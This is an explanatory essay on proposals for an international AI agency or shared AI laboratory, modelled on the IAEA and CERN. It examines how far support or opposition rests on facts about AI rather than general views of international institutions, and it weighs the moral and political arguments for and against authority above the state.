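# Internationalism, Sovereignty and Proposals for a Global AI Agency or Shared AI Laboratory

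## The bodies proposed and the outlooks behind them

Proposals for the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) often borrow from two organisations. An "IAEA for AI" would inspect the companies and data centres that build the most capable systems, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna inspects nuclear material. A "CERN for AI" would be a laboratory owned jointly by several states, like the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The first idea reached a wide public in spring 2023. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that three founders of the AI company OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called that spring for an IAEA to oversee work towards superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. He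 was still pressing for international governance in November 2026, when he asked UN member states to develop a framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Some people find such bodies an obvious answer, and others find them futile or dangerous. Most people on both sides already had views on international institutions in general. It is therefore hard to tell from a proposal or an objection alone how much of the writer's confidence rests on facts about AI and how much on trust or distrust of international institutions.

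### What the IAEA and CERN do

The IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. These checks, known as safeguards, rest on agreements with individual states. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, as the disarmament centre VCDNP (2022) explains. In 2024, by the IAEA's own count, 182 states had comprehensive agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan had agreements covering particular items, and the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT had voluntary ones covering selected facilities. Inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field that year. Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report breaches to the Director General, who passes them to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council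 and General Assembly. The agency itself can only withdraw help and materials and suspend a member's privileges. Harsher penalties are up to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them.

CERN is a treaty organisation that builds particle accelerators for its members to share. Twelve European states signed CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which limits the organisation to fundamental research, rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. Each member has one vote in the governing Council and pays according to its national income. Members' contributions for 2026 total about 1.23 billion Swiss francs, of which Germany pays 20% and Serbia 0.3%, according to CERN's budget figures. CERN now has 25 members, and its *Our Member States* lists the United States and Japan as observers.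 CERN spends much of its budget on the accelerators, while funding agencies in member and non-member countries pay for the experiments that use them.

The IAEA and CERN differ most in what they may do to a state. IAEA inspectors enter a country to look for something its government may be hiding. CERN does not inspect its members' laboratories. A member may withhold information from CERN if it thinks its security is at stake, and a country can decline to join and do its physics at home. But the IAEA's authority over states also begins with their consent. Its Statute requires "due observance of the sovereign rights of States" and allows members to withdraw.

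### The designs for AI

*International AI Institutions*, by the legal researchers Maas and Villalobos (2023), is the fullest survey of the proposals. It reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven institutional models according to what each body would do. The power these bodies would have over states varies a good deal between models, and sometimes within one.

| Institutional model | Usual precedent | One proposal for AI | Power over states |
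|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | An Intergovernmental Panel on AI, which France and Canada envisaged in 2018 | None; it publishes findings |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | G7 group of rich democracies | An International AI Organisation in a neutral country, issuing non-binding standards | None in law; members press one another |
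| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | A body that certifies countries' AI oversight | Some, if members shut uncertified countries out of their markets |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA | An "IAEA for superintelligence" | Considerable: inspections, licences, bans |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | A Geotechnology Stability Board | Usually little; it warns and coordinates |
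| International joint research | CERN | A shared, open supercomputing centre | None, unless the laboratory has a monopoly |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | A Frontier AI Collaborative that buys or builds AI for its members | Little, though it can attach conditions to access |

Proposals for an international AI agency follow the enforcement model but vary widely in severity. Altman and the other OpenAI founders wanted an authority able to inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers meet safety standards, and restrict how far they deploy a system. A milder design by Lewis Ho and others could rely partly on self-reporting and might also include inspections of large data centres. The campaign group PauseAI would have an agency approve every training run above a compute threshold, which is the amount of computation beyond which a rule applies to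 a model.

Other designs go much further. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed a "global watchdog agency" with legal authority to intercept and halt unlawful projects, and Nindler would use force authorised by the Security Council to back an agency in extreme cases. Turchin and others accepted that the body they had in mind would be "functionally equivalent to a world government". By contrast, the IAEA's inspectors examine and report, and its Board asks a state to comply. Someone who favours an "IAEA for AI" may therefore want an agency that does rather less than the IAEA does now, or a great deal more.

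Proposals for shared AI laboratories vary just as much. Philipp Slusallek, a German computer scientist, wants a "CERN for AI" whose partners share data and knowledge freely, as CERN's do. LAION, a network for open AI research, asked for a facility with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, overseen by elected institutions in the participating countries. Neither plan would stop others from building AI. Miotti's "Multilateral AGI Consortium", however, would run the world's only advanced AI facility, while a global moratorium kept everyone else below a compute threshold. Its precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority hold a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities. A laboratory with a monopoly needs an enforcement agency to find and stop rivals, even if the proposal doesn't include one. Daniel Dewey, who also discussed a joint project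 with a monopoly, conceded that it might be politically intractable.

A scientific panel requires the least of governments. The IPCC describes its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive", and an AI panel modeled on it would measure progress and risks and leave the response to others. A forum for talks requires a little more, because states that meet regularly may settle on shared norms and embarrass those who ignore them. The United Nations already has one of each for AI, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue. But a state faces no penalty for ignoring what it agreed to in a forum. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted in 2021. Fewer than a quarter went on to work with UNESCO on the policy tools it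 proposed, and the rest faced no consequences.

The seven models do not include a club of leading states, because "club" describes who belongs to a body, not what it does. Any of the seven could in principle admit every country or only a handful. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the 43 works reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), sets out three commitments for members. They would regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) at home, share its benefits broadly, and together restrict supplies of essential inputs, such as advanced chips, to states that stay out. Members of the certification scheme in the table would similarly put up trade barriers against countries without a certificate. Both plans would put pressure mainly on outsiders, who had no vote on the rules. Hatz notes that such clubs risk dividing the world into tiers,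 a complaint that critics also make about the nuclear regime. As a practical argument for clubs, Roberts and colleagues observe that so few countries can develop advanced AI that, legitimacy aside, an agreement between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to deal with the main risks.

Creating a new body is only one way to govern AI across borders. Maas and Villalobos list several others, including passing national laws that have effects abroad, applying existing international law, and adapting existing organisations. Roberts and colleagues prefer to strengthen the organisations that already exist. A person can therefore oppose an international AI agency and still want more international cooperation on AI.

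Maas and Villalobos also concluded that most of the proposals are vague and do not specify the attributes a body would need to do its job. If a proposal leaves open who inspects, what they may see and what follows a violation, readers have to fill in the details, probably from what they already think of international bodies. Their confidence in the proposal then seems to come partly from those existing views.

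### Four outlooks

An internationalist favours solving shared problems through international cooperation, even if states must give up some sovereignty, meaning final authority over their own affairs. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, takes this position in *Global Governance of AI*. It holds that sharing the benefits of AI and containing its risks will require one or more international institutions that implement and enforce rules.

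A multilateralist more specifically prefers rules agreed among many states, usually in standing organisations, to action by one state or a few. Guterres is a clear example. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that in November 2026 he appealed to the whole UN membership and argued that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it. An internationalist who would rather start with a club of chip-making democracies is not a multilateralist in this sense.

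Cosmopolitanism is the moral view that all people deserve equal concern, whatever their country. The British political theorist David Held built a theory of global democracy on this view, but the view alone does not determine which institutions would serve people best.

A sovereigntist holds that final authority should stay with the state and distrusts international bodies that could bind it. Donald Trump took this position when he told the UN General Assembly in 2018, "We reject the ideology of globalism".

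People's views do not fit well on a single scale from cosmopolitan to sovereigntist. A cosmopolitan may distrust the United Nations because it seats governments, some of which treat their own people badly. Held himself did not admire the system as it stood. Roberts and colleagues draw on his work with Thomas Hale for their account of institutional dysfunction, in which the post-war organisations tied states together but then failed to adapt to the larger membership, harder problems and overlapping mandates that followed. Maas and Villalobos cite an objection based on liberty from Howard, who argues that centralised control over frontier AI, whether national or global, would help already powerful companies and anyone willing to steal a model. A cosmopolitan could accept that argument without caring about sovereignty.

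Sovereigntists sometimes want international inspectors. In November 2025, the Trump administration asked the IAEA's Board for a "clear and comprehensive mandate" for the agency's work in Iran (*U.S. Statement*, 2025). In September 2026, it joined Britain, France and Germany in submitting a resolution to refer Iran to the Security Council, and the Board passed it by 23 votes to 3 (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). This is fairly weak evidence of a sovereigntist accepting limits, since the inspectors were going to Iran, not the United States. Ronald Reagan is a better example. His administration took the United States out of UNESCO in 1984, but in 1987 he signed a missile treaty with the Soviet Union that allowed Soviet inspectors onto American bases.

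In poorer countries, internationalism and the desire for sovereignty often go together. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) defends freely downloadable AI models as a route to sovereign AI capacity for the Global South, and also calls for a multilateral body with functions like the IAEA's. At the summit in Barbados where Guterres made his appeal, the host prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She also reported that participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

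### Why the source of confidence matters

A label, then, does not explain why someone supports or opposes an international AI agency. Their reason may be specific to AI, meaning that it depends on some fact about the technology, such as that training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips that inspectors could find the buildings that house them. Or it may come from a general outlook, meaning what the person believed about international institutions before considering anything particular to AI. "Global dangers need global institutions" and "international bodies always end up serving somebody else's interests" are both reasons of this second kind, and either could be used just as well in an argument about pandemics or the seabed.

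This difference affects how a reader can check a claim. Engineers can assess a claim about chips, though it could turn out to be wrong next year. A claim about institutions has to be checked against the history of institutions, and technical detail about AI will not make it stronger. The difference also affects how much weight to give agreement. If twenty experts support an agency and all of them have supported similar agencies for other technologies, their agreement may tell us little more about AI than one expert's opinion would. The same applies to twenty sovereigntists who agree on the opposite conclusion.

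A general outlook can still be useful in thinking about AI. Someone who has spent thirty years watching governments keep or break their agreements has learned something, and how far it applies to AI depends on how closely AI resembles the things those agreements covered.

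## How to tell an argument about AI from general faith in institutions

Most people who take a side on an international AI agency probably have some reasons specific to AI and others that come from their general outlook. They rarely say how much each contributes, and they may not know. Four tests can help a reader work it out, although none is decisive alone.

### Four tests

The simplest test is to replace AI in the argument with another technology and see whether the argument still works. "Global dangers need global institutions" works as well for engineered viruses. The argument that inspectors could find frontier AI developers by their chip-filled buildings fails for viruses, because a virus laboratory can fit into a few ordinary rooms.

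A fair substitute for AI must lack the feature that the argument depends on. The argument about chips works fairly well for uranium enrichment, but that does not make it a general argument, because enrichment also needs large plants and specialised equipment. A reader should also check whether the conclusion depends on the facts about AI. A proposal might spend ten pages on how fast AI is improving and then conclude that only a global body would have the legitimacy to govern it. If the conclusion follows equally well without those pages, the argument is really about legitimacy.

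Substitution can show that a reason is general, but not that it is bad or that someone's published reason is the one that convinced them.

To learn what convinces people, researchers can survey a large number of them and test whether views about AI or views about international cooperation predict support for an agency. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, respondents with internationalist attitudes preferred international rules to national ones, while those with nationalist attitudes had almost no preference. The questions have to measure the two kinds of view separately, which is difficult. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more supportive of regulation, but that trust could come from their view of government, of AI, or both.

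Even a well-designed survey can mislead here, because a belief that everyone shares cannot predict differences between people. If all the respondents thought AI was dangerous, that belief would not explain why only some of them wanted an agency, even though every supporter might drop the idea on learning that AI was safe. A correlation across thousands of people also doesn't show why any one of them holds their view.

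Separation is a test that uses people whose position on AI goes against their general outlook, and it needs only a few of them. Examples would be a sovereigntist who wants binding inspections of AI in their own country, or an internationalist who expects an AI agency to fail. Something other than their outlook must have persuaded them, and it may well be a fact about AI. Similarly, in the climate debate, Eli Lehrer, the president of a free-market think tank, accepts that humans are warming the planet and favours a carbon tax, according to R Street Institute's *Strange bedfellows?*.

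Such cases show that a general outlook does not decide everyone's position, but they don't show how often it does. The conflict also has to be real, and the Trump administration's support for inspections in Iran is hardly an example. An internationalist may oppose an AI agency out of a general distrust of concentrated power, in which case one general outlook has outweighed another.

A reader can apply the revision test by checking whether someone's confidence changes when the facts about AI change. Suppose engineers found a way to train a frontier model on ordinary computers scattered across hundreds of sites. Anyone who believed inspections would work because data centres are easy to find should then become less confident. If they stay just as confident, or quickly produce a new reason for the same conclusion, the data centres were probably not their main reason. Likewise, a sovereigntist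 who says inspections are hopeless because software is easy to hide should become less sceptical if someone develops a reliable way to detect training runs.

However, people who don't change their minds when given new information may not be biased, since someone who already has a great deal of evidence should change their view only a little on hearing one more fact. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* describes an experiment in which information about the scientific consensus changed people's beliefs in the short run, but did not increase their support for policy action or their willingness to donate. It lists partisan bias and strong priors among the possible explanations.

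Confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the US government's ability to regulate AI. A Republican administration was in office at the time, which may explain the shift better than any change in the technology.

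### A worked example

It is easier to trace a disagreement about an agency if each person breaks their confidence into parts. Suppose an agency succeeds only if the major powers agree to create it, its inspectors detect any state that cheats, and other governments respond effectively. The chance of success is then:

P(success) = P(agreement) × P(detection, given agreement) × P(effective response, given detection)

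An internationalist and a sovereigntist might give the same estimates for agreement and detection but differ about the response. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Agreement | Detection | Effective response | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationalist | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 12.6% |
| Sovereigntist | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.6% |
| Internationalist, after bad news about detection | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.3% |
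| Sovereigntist, after bad news about detection | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.8% |

At the start, the internationalist thinks success is 3.5 times as likely as the sovereigntist does. Then both learn that developers can hide training runs more easily than they had thought, and both halve their estimates for detection. This halves their estimates of success too, so the ratio between them is still 3.5. It comes entirely from their estimates of how likely governments are to respond to a violation (0.7 and 0.2), so no discovery about chips or data centres that they both accept will reduce it. Their disagreement over whether governments act against states that break agreements is about institutions, not AI.

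The bad news about detection could still change whether one of them supports an agency. Suppose both think an agency is worth creating if it has at least a 10% chance of success. The internationalist would switch from support to opposition as their estimate fell from 12.6% to 6.3%, while the sovereigntist would oppose it throughout. A fact about AI can therefore change someone's position without explaining why they disagreed with someone else.

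Real disagreements usually involve more than one of the estimates. If the sovereigntist had put the chance of detection at 0.3 from the start, and the internationalist at 0.6, the gap would have been sevenfold, a factor of 2 from detection multiplied by 3.5 from the response. Technical evidence could remove the factor of 2 but leave the 3.5-fold difference over the response.

The reason for choosing a particular number also matters. A person might put the probability of an effective response at 0.2 because permanent members of the Security Council can veto penalties, which is a point about institutions. Another might choose 0.2 because a state secretly training a powerful model could gain a decisive lead within weeks, before even willing governments had time to act. That reason is about AI, so the dispute over the response would be partly technical. The substitution test helps tell these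 reasons apart, because only the point about vetoes applies to nearly any technology.

### When a general outlook is good evidence

Somebody who knows nothing about AI could still have good grounds for an estimate of 0.2. They could start from a base rate, meaning how often similar cases have turned out a certain way. If most earlier agencies had caught violators and governments had then done nothing, we would need a reason to expect an AI agency to do better. The historical record is relevant even if it turns out to be better or worse than that.

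Facts about AI should then move the estimate up or down from the base rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one person thinks 30% of comparable agencies have succeeded and another thinks 10%. Both then learn that frontier AI needs large, visible facilities, and they agree that successful agencies were twice as likely as failed ones to deal with technologies of that sort. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, each person doubles their odds of success. The optimist goes from 3:7 to 6:7, or about 46%, and the pessimist goes from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18%. They still disagree, though both have properly accounted for the same fact. A reader applying the revision test should therefore check whether people change their estimates, without expecting them to agree.

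A well-known weakness of base rates is that someone has to decide which cases are comparable. An optimist might count the international bodies that set aviation rules and led the eradication of smallpox, while a pessimist might count the failed disarmament talks of the 1930s. If people choose cases to suit their outlook, the base rate only reflects the opinion they started with. It is better evidence when they choose the cases before looking at the results and can say what those cases have in common with AI.

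Some people got their outlook from their party, their profession or their friends rather than from any record. That is a reason to give their confidence less weight, but it does not show that they are wrong. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim merely because of where it came from. In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis mocked a common form of this fallacy, which he named "Bulverism", in which a person assumes without argument that an opponent is mistaken and then explains how the opponent came to hold the mistaken view.

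Arguments about AI often come close to judging a claim by the motives behind it. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts older industries, which met the threat of regulation by sowing doubt about the evidence against their products, with AI companies, which talk at length about potential future risks. This may correctly explain why the companies talk this way, and the risks could still be real. Similarly, someone may support an AI agency because they have always wanted stronger global institutions, and AI may still need such an agency. Lehrer made the same point when he said that people who use climate change to promote an agenda they already had "may well be right."

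The origin of people's beliefs still affects how much weight to give their agreement. The twenty experts, for example, had all supported similar agencies for other technologies. In such cases a reader has to look at the argument itself, or at people who could have taken either side.

### Solution aversion

A person's outlook on institutions may affect how dangerous they think AI is, so beliefs about the two may not be as separate as the tests so far imply. Psychologists have studied a similar effect called "solution aversion", a tendency to doubt that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed solution.

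*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reported four studies of how disliking a solution can lead people to deny the problem, three on environmental problems and one on crime. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes the climate experiment. Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, and then evaluated a policy for dealing with the warming. The policy was either government regulation, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market approach, such as green technology. Among Republicans who read about regulation, 22% said they believed temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 55% of those who read about the free-market approach. The type of policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

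The study on crime found a similar effect among liberals. Participants who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often violent home break-ins happen when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. Disliking a proposed solution can therefore lead people on either side of politics to play down the problem.

These experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants. Divided evenly between two parties and two policies, even 188 people would leave only 47 in each group, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Later results have been mixed. Chu, Yang and Liu (2021), in *Not my pandemic*, showed 438 Americans a one-minute video about COVID-19 that stressed either government regulation or market competition. Participants then estimated how many people would die by the end of 2020 if the public followed health guidelines, and how many if it did not. Conservatives gave higher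 estimates after the market video, but only for the scenario where people followed the guidelines. Strong supporters of free markets did too, but only for the other scenario. Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, tested a technological solution, large-scale intervention in the climate. Contrary to earlier research, reading about it did not make conservatives any less sceptical that humans are changing the climate.

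A compulsory solution may also have opposing effects on whether people acknowledge the problem. Jin, Fitzsimons and Kay (2025), in *Exploring the counteractive effects of mandating diversity training*, ran four experiments comparing mandatory with optional training. Mandatory training provoked resentment, which led participants, especially conservatives, to deny that social inequity was a problem. But the mandate also signalled that the problem was important, which partly counteracted the denial. A proposal for compulsory AI inspections could plausibly have both effects.

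Some of this behaviour may be reasonable. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) compares it to a patient who starts to question a diagnosis on hearing how gruelling the treatment would be. The patient is right to want a second opinion, since a mistake would do more harm, but the harshness of the treatment doesn't make the illness less likely. Similarly, a sovereigntist can fairly ask for stronger evidence of danger before accepting a powerful international agency, but would be mistaken to lower their estimate of the danger only because an agency is the proposed remedy.

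Sovereigntists who hear about the dangers of advanced AI mainly from people who want a global body to control it might come to doubt the dangers because they dislike the global body. Internationalists who like the idea of a global agency might overrate the dangers, but underrate them on hearing that the answer was for one country to stay ahead of all the others. Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, use the term "solution attraction" for people's tendency to exaggerate a problem when its proposed solution fits their politics. In four experiments, they paired issues that did not divide liberals from conservatives with ideological solutions, and the two groups then disagreed about how important the issues were.

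The prediction test has a serious problem if some people fear AI partly because they like the idea of an agency, since their answers about AI would then also reflect their general outlook. A survey might find that fear of AI predicted support for an agency much better than internationalism did. Facts about AI would then seem to be driving the support, even if some of it came from that general outlook.

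No published experiment appears to have tested solution aversion directly on AI. *How new issues become polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 US state legislators and four case studies, names preferred policy tools as one of four possible triggers of partisan division over AI. It addresses a related question, how parties come to divide over AI policy, rather than whether disliking a policy makes people doubt the danger. A message test by the consultancy Engagious, *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), found conservatives "grudgingly willing to accept government regulation" after they had heard about AI's present problems and future risks. A test of solution aversion would need to present the regulation first and then measure belief in the risks.

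Such a test would not be hard to run. Researchers could measure participants' views of international institutions, then give everyone the same description of a danger from AI. They would randomly assign participants to read that the remedy was an international inspectorate, that it was a national regulator, or nothing about a remedy. Everyone would then estimate how likely the danger was. If sovereigntists who read about the inspectorate gave lower estimates than sovereigntists who read about no remedy, that would be evidence of aversion. Higher estimates from internationalists on the same comparison would be evidence of attraction. AI is a fairly suitable subject because Americans have not yet divided over it as sharply as over older issues. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas, AI regulation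 drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, at 24%.

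## Moral and political arguments for authority above the state, and the sovereigntist replies

The case for putting some authority over AI above the state rests mainly on four arguments. Each combines a premise about the technology with a moral or political premise that people applied to other matters long before AI. A sovereigntist can reject either premise.

| Argument | Moral or political premise | Premise about AI | Conclusion |
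|---|---|---|---|
| Affected people | People should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them | A few companies and governments make choices about frontier AI that affect everyone | People in other countries need a body that gives them a say |
| Cross-border harm | States acting alone do too little to prevent harm to others | AI can do harm across borders, and one country's rules cannot keep it out | States need common rules |
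| Sole control | Nobody should hold unchecked power over everyone else | Whoever first builds superintelligence could gain that power | States should control it jointly |
| Shared benefits | Everyone has a fair claim to some of the gains from a technology this important | Without a common rule, most of the gains will go to a few countries | A common body should distribute them |

### A say for everyone affected

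The all-affected principle, the premise that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, underlies much of the theory of cosmopolitan democracy. In *Cosmopolitan Democracy* (2011), Archibugi and Held define cosmopolitan democracy as an attempt to create democratic governance at several levels, including the global one. Citizens would take part in world politics independently of their own governments. They admitted that efforts to put the idea into practice had so far achieved "very modest results".

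*The Right to AI* (2025) applies the principle to systems that influence who gets a loan or a university place. A national parliament could deal with those systems. The argument supports an authority above the state only when the people making a decision and the people affected by it live in different countries. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well, and most governments have had little part in writing the rules. Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries, the members of the G7, were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred were party to none.

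Sovereigntists can reply that the principle would give foreigners a vote on far too many decisions. A rise in American interest rates can push a foreign government towards default, yet almost nobody thinks foreigners should vote on it. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* raises the deeper objection that the principle cannot settle who should vote, because who is affected depends on what is decided, which in turn depends on who votes. The philosopher Robert Goodin avoided this circle by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. The paper accepts this as the only coherent reading of the principle, but that reading includes almost everyone in almost every decision, so the principle no longer identifies a distinct electorate for any of them. Even if everyone affected should have a say, it does not follow that they should have an equal one.

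These difficulties matter less if the danger is extinction. Everyone has roughly the same stake in a training run that might kill everyone, so nobody has to work out who should get a vote. This argument depends on how dangerous AI is, and it would apply equally to any technology as dangerous, such as one that could be used to engineer a plague. It also doesn't show that people need a vote in a global body. Their governments could speak for them in treaty negotiations, which most sovereigntists would accept. Archibugi and Held would object that many governments don't represent their people.

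### Harms that cross borders

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes the argument from cross-border harm, that single countries struggle to constrain AI and none can escape its effects. The report is by a largely Chinese group of experts with one Chinese and one British-based leader. Its evidence is rather weak. It cites the EU's cybersecurity agency, which recorded 11,079 incidents in the year to June 2024, of which 322 (about 3%) affected several member states. These figures cover cyberattacks in general, with or without AI. The true cross-border share is probably higher, since an attack on one country may come from another.

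The theoretical case for authority above the state is stronger. A country that slows down its own AI companies bears the whole loss, while every other country shares the gain in safety. Each country therefore has a reason to do less than all of them would like. Companies can also move to the countries with the loosest rules.

A sovereigntist can accept all this and still reject an authority above the state, because states can agree on common rules without one. The legal scholar Ilya Somin makes this reply in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, citing the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, and the World Trade Organization. He argues that when a few powers cause most of a problem, they can solve it by a deal among themselves, since each knows the deal will probably collapse if it cheats.

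Whether Somin's argument works for AI depends on how many countries can build the most capable systems. Chesterman describes computing power, cloud services and model development as concentrated in a few firms in a few jurisdictions, which suits the argument. The argument would fit much less well if training became cheap enough for forty countries to do it.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether anyone could enforce global limits without watching every use of AI, and concludes that the United States should concentrate on domestic rules. This objection is strong against limits on how people use AI, since they use it on ordinary computers everywhere, but weaker against limits on training, as long as training needs large data centres.

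Some arguments for authority above the state depend very little on AI. *The Time of Perils* (2025) uses theories of international relations to argue that humanity will probably unite under a "world system of governance", which would reduce the risk of extinction from new technologies, disease and natural hazards. The same reasoning applies to asteroids, so it is best judged as a claim about institutions.

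### Control of a decisive technology

The argument about sole control depends most on a claim about AI. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), even a successful American project to build superintelligence would endanger American democracy, because the Constitution's checks and balances would depend on the goodwill of the few people who controlled the system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the same point about private companies, which it considers most likely to build it.

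Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, suggests in *AGI and World Government* (2026) that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. To gain that much power, the project would need an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI so quickly that rivals can't catch up. If that is a serious possibility, Forethought would rather see a coalition of democracies in charge than one government, because the others could resist if one member became authoritarian.

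Sovereigntists usually dislike unchecked power as much as anyone, so they are more likely to dispute the prediction or the remedy. Even people who take the prediction seriously are uncertain about it. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a plan for a shared project in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* (2026), but says he has become more hesitant about it. He now thinks it more likely that the explosion will be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to build systems that do what people intend.

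The remedy doesn't follow from the premises either. If nobody should have sole control, that is also a reason to deny it to a joint body. The argument leaves out the possibility that several competing projects would be safer than one shared project.

### Sharing the benefits

Cosmopolitans can defend sharing by arguing that everyone's welfare counts equally. Others defend it because people around the world produced the data that companies use to train their models. Countries start from unequal positions. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, while the United States has almost half of the world's data centres.

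A sovereigntist can answer that trade, aid and freely downloadable models spread benefits without any authority above the state. A supplier can withdraw access, but so can an international body, and it might demand obedience in return for access. The argument therefore supports guaranteed access better than power to regulate. Nobody can yet settle whether AI will take over most valuable work, but if it did, the argument would be stronger, because a country without a share in AI would have little left to sell.

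### Accountability and votes

The best-known objection to international authority comes from the American democratic theorist Robert Dahl, who wrote in *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999) that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". Citizens already find it hard to influence their own country's foreign policy. They would have even less influence over officials who answer to many governments and decide by bargaining with each other.

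Dahl's claim is compatible with thinking that an undemocratic body is sometimes worth having, so a sovereigntist who uses it against an AI agency must add the premise that only institutions citizens can control may bind them. The American legal scholar Jeremy Rabkin takes roughly this view. He considers multilateral bodies illegitimate because elites set their agendas and voters neither gave them power nor can directly hold them to account.

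Adding votes would not easily solve the problem. *A comment on Dahl's skepticism*, an economist's response in the same volume, points out that member states differ enormously in population and are usually not all democracies. For example, *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes the Forum of Small States as a group of 108 countries with fewer than 10 million people each. These countries make up more than half of the UN's 193 members but have a combined population below 1.1 billion, less than 14% of the world's. They could outvote everyone else if each country had one vote, while India and China would have more than a third of the votes between them if each person had one.

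Defenders of international bodies reply that democracies already give power to courts and central banks that voters can't remove. Allen Buchanan, Robert Keohane and Andrew Moravcsik, whom Archibugi and Held count among their critics, think international institutions need to be accountable and legitimate but not necessarily democratic. An AI agency would also take decisions away from unelected company executives.

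The comparison with companies is fair, but it also supports the sovereigntist, because a legislature can change the law that governs a company within a year, while changing a treaty requires the consent of other states. Like nuclear inspectors, an AI agency would have to keep much of its work secret, because that work would concern model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and security flaws. This secrecy would make the agency harder to hold to account than most international bodies.

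A related objection is that authority above the state gives votes to rivals and autocracies. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) see China's AI diplomacy at the United Nations as a threat to the American lead. Forethought bases its concern on a survey in 24 countries, in which 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project. It takes this gap as a reason to limit control to democracies, although opinion polls are an imperfect guide to how governments would vote.

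Internationalists can object that a democratic club would not give everyone affected a say, and that excluding China from control might make China race harder. Forethought replies that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens increases the number of people with a say by eight orders of magnitude, while including the rest of humanity adds only one or two more. This is a reasonable way to think about diversity of views, but it is unlikely to satisfy the billions of people left out, who would still complain that others are deciding for them.

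### Agreements that states keep when it suits them

The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argued in *The Limits of International Law* (2005) that states follow international law when it serves their interests and that the law has little influence of its own on their behavior. If they are right, states would obey an AI agency's rules only for as long as they wanted to. Chesterman describes a pattern consistent with this in the talks on autonomous weapons, where the more able states were to deploy the weapons, the less willing they tended to be to accept even non-binding commitments.

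This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because an agency can change what is in a state's interest. Suppose a state would gain *g* by cheating, has a probability *d* of being caught, and would lose *r* if other states responded. A self-interested state keeps the agreement when:

g < d × r

Inspectors raise *d*, so even a government with no respect for international law may comply, and may trust others to comply for the same reason.

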